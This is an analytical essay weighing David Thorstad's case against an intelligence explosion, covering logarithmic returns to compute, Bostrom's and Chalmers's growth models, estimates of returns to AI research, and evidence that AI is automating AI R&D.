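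The date on which a machine first does something also does not depend on the scale used to measure ability. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, whether one measures skill in Elo points or odds. One can therefore measure the time between milestones and check whether they arrived earlier or later than forecasters expected. The choice of milestones is still open to argument. Lewis warns that forecasters sometimes extend a trend to a threshold, such as a one-month time horizon, without examining whether reaching it would transform the economy.

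Comparing the money or compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance is the most precise approach. Two equally good models remain equal even if the performance scale is relabeled, and dollars and FLOP are ratio scales. Ho and colleagues' estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year is therefore a meaningful statement about exponential change. So is Hippke's finding that a chess program from 2013 needed 32 times as much compute to match one from 2021. The rate can differ between performance levels. The price of answering difficult science questions, for example, fell between 1.7-fold and 31-fold a year depending on the score. These comparisons also measure only efficiency. A method that needs a tenth of the compute to match an older model is ten times as efficient, but, as Lewis points out, using it with the original amount of compute would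 not necessarily make a model ten times as capable.

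## Do logarithmic returns to compute rule out a rapid rise in machine intelligence?

Logarithmic returns alone do not rule out a rapid rise. With such returns, intelligence rises linearly as long as effective compute, which combines hardware with better methods, grows at a constant percentage rate. That rate could increase if AI systems take over AI research. Growth in intelligence would then speed up if each advance made research faster by more than it made the next advance harder. Current estimates slightly favour acceleration, but they are too uncertain to settle the question.

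### The case against an explosion

The statistician I.J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design an even better machine, which could design a better one still. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes how fast they would improve after that. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Research productivity falls over time, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.
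2. Hardware progress runs into physical and economic limits, such as heat, energy and the cost of factories.
3. Performance has risen at best linearly while compute has risen exponentially.
4. Exponential growth in intelligence would therefore need faster-than-exponential growth in compute.
5. Compute is unlikely to grow that fast for long, so nobody should expect an intelligence explosion without strong evidence for one.

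His examples of falling productivity include Moore's law, which took ever more researchers to sustain, and drug development. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to over 40 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. In the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. He also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back self-improvement, as in Amdahl's law, where speeding up nine tenths of an algorithm makes the whole at most ten times as fast.

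Logarithmic returns do mean that exponential growth in intelligence requires enormous amounts of compute. If intelligence is the base-10 logarithm of the number of operations, an intelligence of 1 requires 10 operations, 2 requires 100, 4 requires 10,000, and 8 requires 100 million. An intelligence of 1,000 would require 10<sup>1,000</sup> operations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10<sup>80</sup>.

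Thorstad draws this conclusion for any "sublinear" growth, meaning growth less than proportional to compute, but it follows only if returns are logarithmic or worse. If intelligence grew with the square root of compute, for example, four times the compute would double it. Compute that doubled every year would then double intelligence every two years, which is exponential growth.

This gap also weakens his best-known example. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, so if intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972. Thorstad expects most readers to find that implausible and concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. This is a good argument against proportionality, but it doesn't establish how much more slowly intelligence grows. If intelligence grew as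 the square root of hardware capacity, computers would be about 5,700 times as intelligent as in 1972, and if it grew as the tenth root, less than six times. Intelligence would have grown exponentially in both cases. The case for logarithmic returns therefore depends on performance records such as chess ratings, which a power law fits about as well as a logarithm does.

### Two assumptions about growth

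One of the argument's two main targets is *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), which relies on the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it started.

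Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He replies that a 10 percent increase in ability may well bring breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent, and gives the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability was only somewhat above average but still led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both objections are sound, and the case for an intelligence explosion needs better evidence than this example.

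Chalmers also anticipated the problem of units, warning that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, "perhaps a logarithmic measure". So he limited the argument to measures that fit the intuitive idea of intelligence well enough. For critics who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, he offered a version that replaces intelligence with any ability, such as programming, that helps a system create successors with more of that ability. Programming now looks like a good choice, because it is one of the areas where AI has improved fastest.

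Bostrom uses a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. If a system supplies its own effort in proportion to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance stays constant, then

dI/dt = cI,

where c is a constant, and growth is exponential. Bostrom makes the stronger assumption that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I. The equation becomes

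dI/dt = cI<sup>2</sup>,

which is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at time 1/(cI<sub>0</sub>), where I<sub>0</sub> is the starting level.

Bostrom bases the stronger assumption on history, arguing that if systems doubled in capacity every 18 months under constant effort, each unit of improvement must have become easier as they improved. Thorstad answers that hardware capacity is not intelligence, and that effort was not constant, since research on chips grew 18-fold. With those corrections, the history of hardware suggests rising recalcitrance. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's evidence, but recalcitrance can rise without slowing growth if optimization power rises faster.

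### When feedback speeds up growth

The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithmic progress makes this condition precise. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a version in which research labour R takes the place of experimental compute:

dA/dt = k × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>,

where A is the efficiency of AI methods, k is a constant, and λ and β again measure how much extra research input helps and how quickly improvements get harder to find. If people do all the research and their number stays the same, R is constant and the growth rate of A falls over time.

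Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to

A<sup>λ−β</sup>.

With logarithmic returns, intelligence rises by a fixed amount whenever A grows tenfold, so the speed at which it rises is proportional to the same expression. Intelligence rises ever faster if λ is larger than β, at a constant speed if they are equal, and ever more slowly if β is larger.

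In the table, the first tenfold gain in efficiency takes 12 months. Each tenfold gain then multiplies both the speed of research and the difficulty of the next gain by the factors shown.

| Time taken | Research 3 times as fast, gains 2 times as hard | Both 2 times | Research 2 times as fast, gains 3 times as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold gain | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
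| Third | 5.3 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| Fifth | 2.4 months | 12 months | 61 months |
| All five | 31 months | 60 months | 158 months |

Returns to compute are logarithmic in every column. Judging by Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 9 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, the accelerating case begins at 9 points a year and reaches about 45 by the fifth gain, compared with 14 in the recent record. If the acceleration continued, the index would reach infinity after 36 months, so some limit would have to stop it before then.

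### Harder discoveries need not mean slower progress

Research productivity falls in all three columns, including the one that accelerates, so whether progress accelerates depends on how much productivity falls. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, for a total of four years. In the history of Moore's law, each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the last. If the work needed for each doubling in Chalmers's example grew at that rate, the total would rise only to about 4.7 years.

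The time it takes to build factories is a much better objection to this scenario, because concrete setting and machinery deliveries cannot speed up as quickly as the designers do. Processor speeds have also barely risen since 2005.

In the comments on Harris's forum summary of the paper, a critic noted that growth models can produce hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns. A commenter who appears to be Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, since one can always assume stronger growth to offset them. The commenter added that diminishing returns were one of five reasons for doubt, and that advocates of a rapid rise still had to give a strong argument for it. Given that concession, the dispute is about evidence, mainly on the sizes of λ and β.

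Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. Growth accelerates when r is above 1, and the table's columns correspond to r values of about 1.6, 1 and 0.6. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data on three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

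Chan and colleagues stress that these estimates rely on limited data and simplified models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a forum post, calls the same evidence suggestive but highly uncertain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that no particular level of intelligence guarantees that r will reach the threshold of 1, so AI systems could do all AI research and still make slower and slower progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and faults Good for treating an explosion as certain.

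Evidence since 2024 supports the claim that AI research gets harder. For example, the compute spent on experiments for each new pretraining method has grown much faster than chips have become cheaper. But this difficulty is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seemed, because AI now does part of the research.

### Better software on the same chips

Since Thorstad wrote, the evidence for physical limits has become stronger for transistors, whose density now doubles only about every four years. It has not become stronger for AI chip performance or the total supply of compute, both of which have kept growing quickly. Gains in the efficiency of AI methods, which have been roughly three- to sixfold a year, don't require smaller transistors. Software also allows faster feedback, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while Chan and colleagues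 note that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

Thorstad replies that software may have limits too. Researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, and if current methods are close to the best possible, little room for improvement remains. Nothing since 2024 suggests that the methods of that time were close. Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with models trained with less than five times GPT-4's estimated training compute. But this doesn't show how much room is left, and the accelerating case in the table needs a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency for its five steps.

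On the forum, Thorstad also pointed to energy, citing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that even human-level AI would require an energy revolution. Energy limits how many chips companies can run, but this is a weaker objection to a feedback loop in software, where the same chips do more research with the same electricity.

Hardware could still slow this loop, because researchers need compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data available imply no software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. It is unclear whether experiments do need this, since researchers can sometimes extrapolate from very small tests. Training time is another constraint, because a large run can take three months or more. Adding AI researchers would not directly shorten a run, although more efficient training would.

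### More researchers or better ones

A developer can get more research done without a more intelligent model by running more copies of the one it has. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. The copies could also work faster than people. In a back-of-the-envelope illustration, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes AI researchers that think 120 times as fast as people, but whose lead over the best human expert is only about three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

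This reply avoids the problem of logarithmic returns, since twice the compute can run twice as many copies of an AI. A commenter on *Summary*, another forum post about Thorstad's paper, considered it the strongest version of the argument for an intelligence explosion. AI could do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people even if it never became orders of magnitude more intelligent.

Tadepalli argues that numbers alone are not enough. By the usual economic model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and he finds this implausible. He instead divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α, and lets σ measure how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With unlimited AI labour, research capacity could exceed that of the human staff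 alone by at most a factor of

(1 − α)<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>.

If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and σ is zero, so that no task can make up for another, the limit on the speed-up is 10, as in Thorstad's bottleneck example. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370. Bottlenecks therefore limit the speed-up in this model, but they could still allow a very large one.

In the model, acceleration lasts only if AI becomes both more efficient, so that the same chips supply more research labour, and more capable, so that it can take on tasks that only people could do before. Tadepalli measures both as returns to research effort, which have to exceed 1.

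| Kind of progress | Central estimate of returns | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

An explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations, which varied the inputs within their uncertainty. It occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85 percent of the fifth where it grew fastest. The model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so the true chance is lower if those are bottlenecks. The capability estimate also relies on METR's time horizons, which measure success on tasks with checkable results.

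### The straight line since 2024

The evidence on performance is mixed. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024, as Thorstad's premise would suggest. But the slope appears to have almost doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's own scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. Logarithmic returns produce a steepening line when effective compute grows at an increasing rate, though other changes could steepen it too.

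Thorstad challenged his critics to name a measure of machine intelligence that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizons are now a serious candidate. He also demanded a link between the measure and the ability to design intelligent machines. Time horizons meet this demand better than chess ratings do, because many of METR's tasks resemble parts of AI research, but they don't fully meet it, because models still do much worse at work that is hard to grade.

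### Altman's three observations

In his February 2025 post *Three Observations*, Altman accepts logarithmic returns but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Thorstad's. He writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals "the log of the resources used to train and run it". He also writes that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

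His figure for costs is reasonable, because the price of reaching a given score on three standard tests fell about 5- to 12-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. If his figure also applied to training, a company with a constant budget could gain a unit of intelligence every year from falling costs alone.

The claim about value matters more. Suppose that each tenfold increase in spending adds one unit of intelligence, and each unit multiplies the value of AI by 20. Adding three units then multiplies spending by 1,000 and value by 8,000. If each unit multiplied value by only 5, three units would multiply value by only 125, and investors would soon stop. Continued investment therefore requires a multiplier of more than 10. Altman's description of value as "super-exponential" implies that the multiplier keeps rising, which is a stronger assumption than his conclusion needs.

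He gives no evidence for it, and he leads a company that depends on such investment. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic did grow 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, when the capability trend implies a gain of about 9 points. That fits the idea that linear gains can be worth exponentially more. But some of the revenue came from new customers for existing abilities, and eight months is too short to show whether the multiplier is rising.

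Even if Altman is right, he has described an explosion in economic value, not in intelligence. In a reply under Harris's summary, someone who appears to be Thorstad makes this distinction, saying that the paper concerns only the technological kind of singularity and leaving the economic kind to economists. The two are connected because revenue pays for chips and research. But revenue can keep compute growing exponentially only until spending reaches the limits of the economy, and with logarithmic returns, an explosion in intelligence needs effective compute to grow faster than exponentially.

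### How long the acceleration would have to last

A commenter on *Summary* asked why an intelligence explosion would need to last for more than a few days. Thorstad answered that a short period of accelerating growth would resemble the rise in world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history like crossing the edge of a black hole. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview recorded in October 2025, he acknowledged that others had built models that support an explosion. He rejected a "weak singularity hypothesis", in which AI merely keeps improving until it reaches human level, as an entirely different claim.

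He is right that this is a different claim, and many of his critics defend a claim between the two. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. That could happen without intelligence growing by orders of magnitude, and a few rounds of feedback might be enough. Evidence against unlimited hyperbolic growth is therefore weak evidence against such a burst. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Thorstad in calling sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, but adds that nobody knows at what point friction would slow the automation of AI research.

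When Thorstad published the paper in 2024, he could fairly say that self-improvement by AI was mostly a hope. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. METR also attributes most of the company's roughly doubled rate of progress to AI. This is the kind of evidence Thorstad had asked for, but there is still little of it. The rate of progress could rise once and then level off, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.
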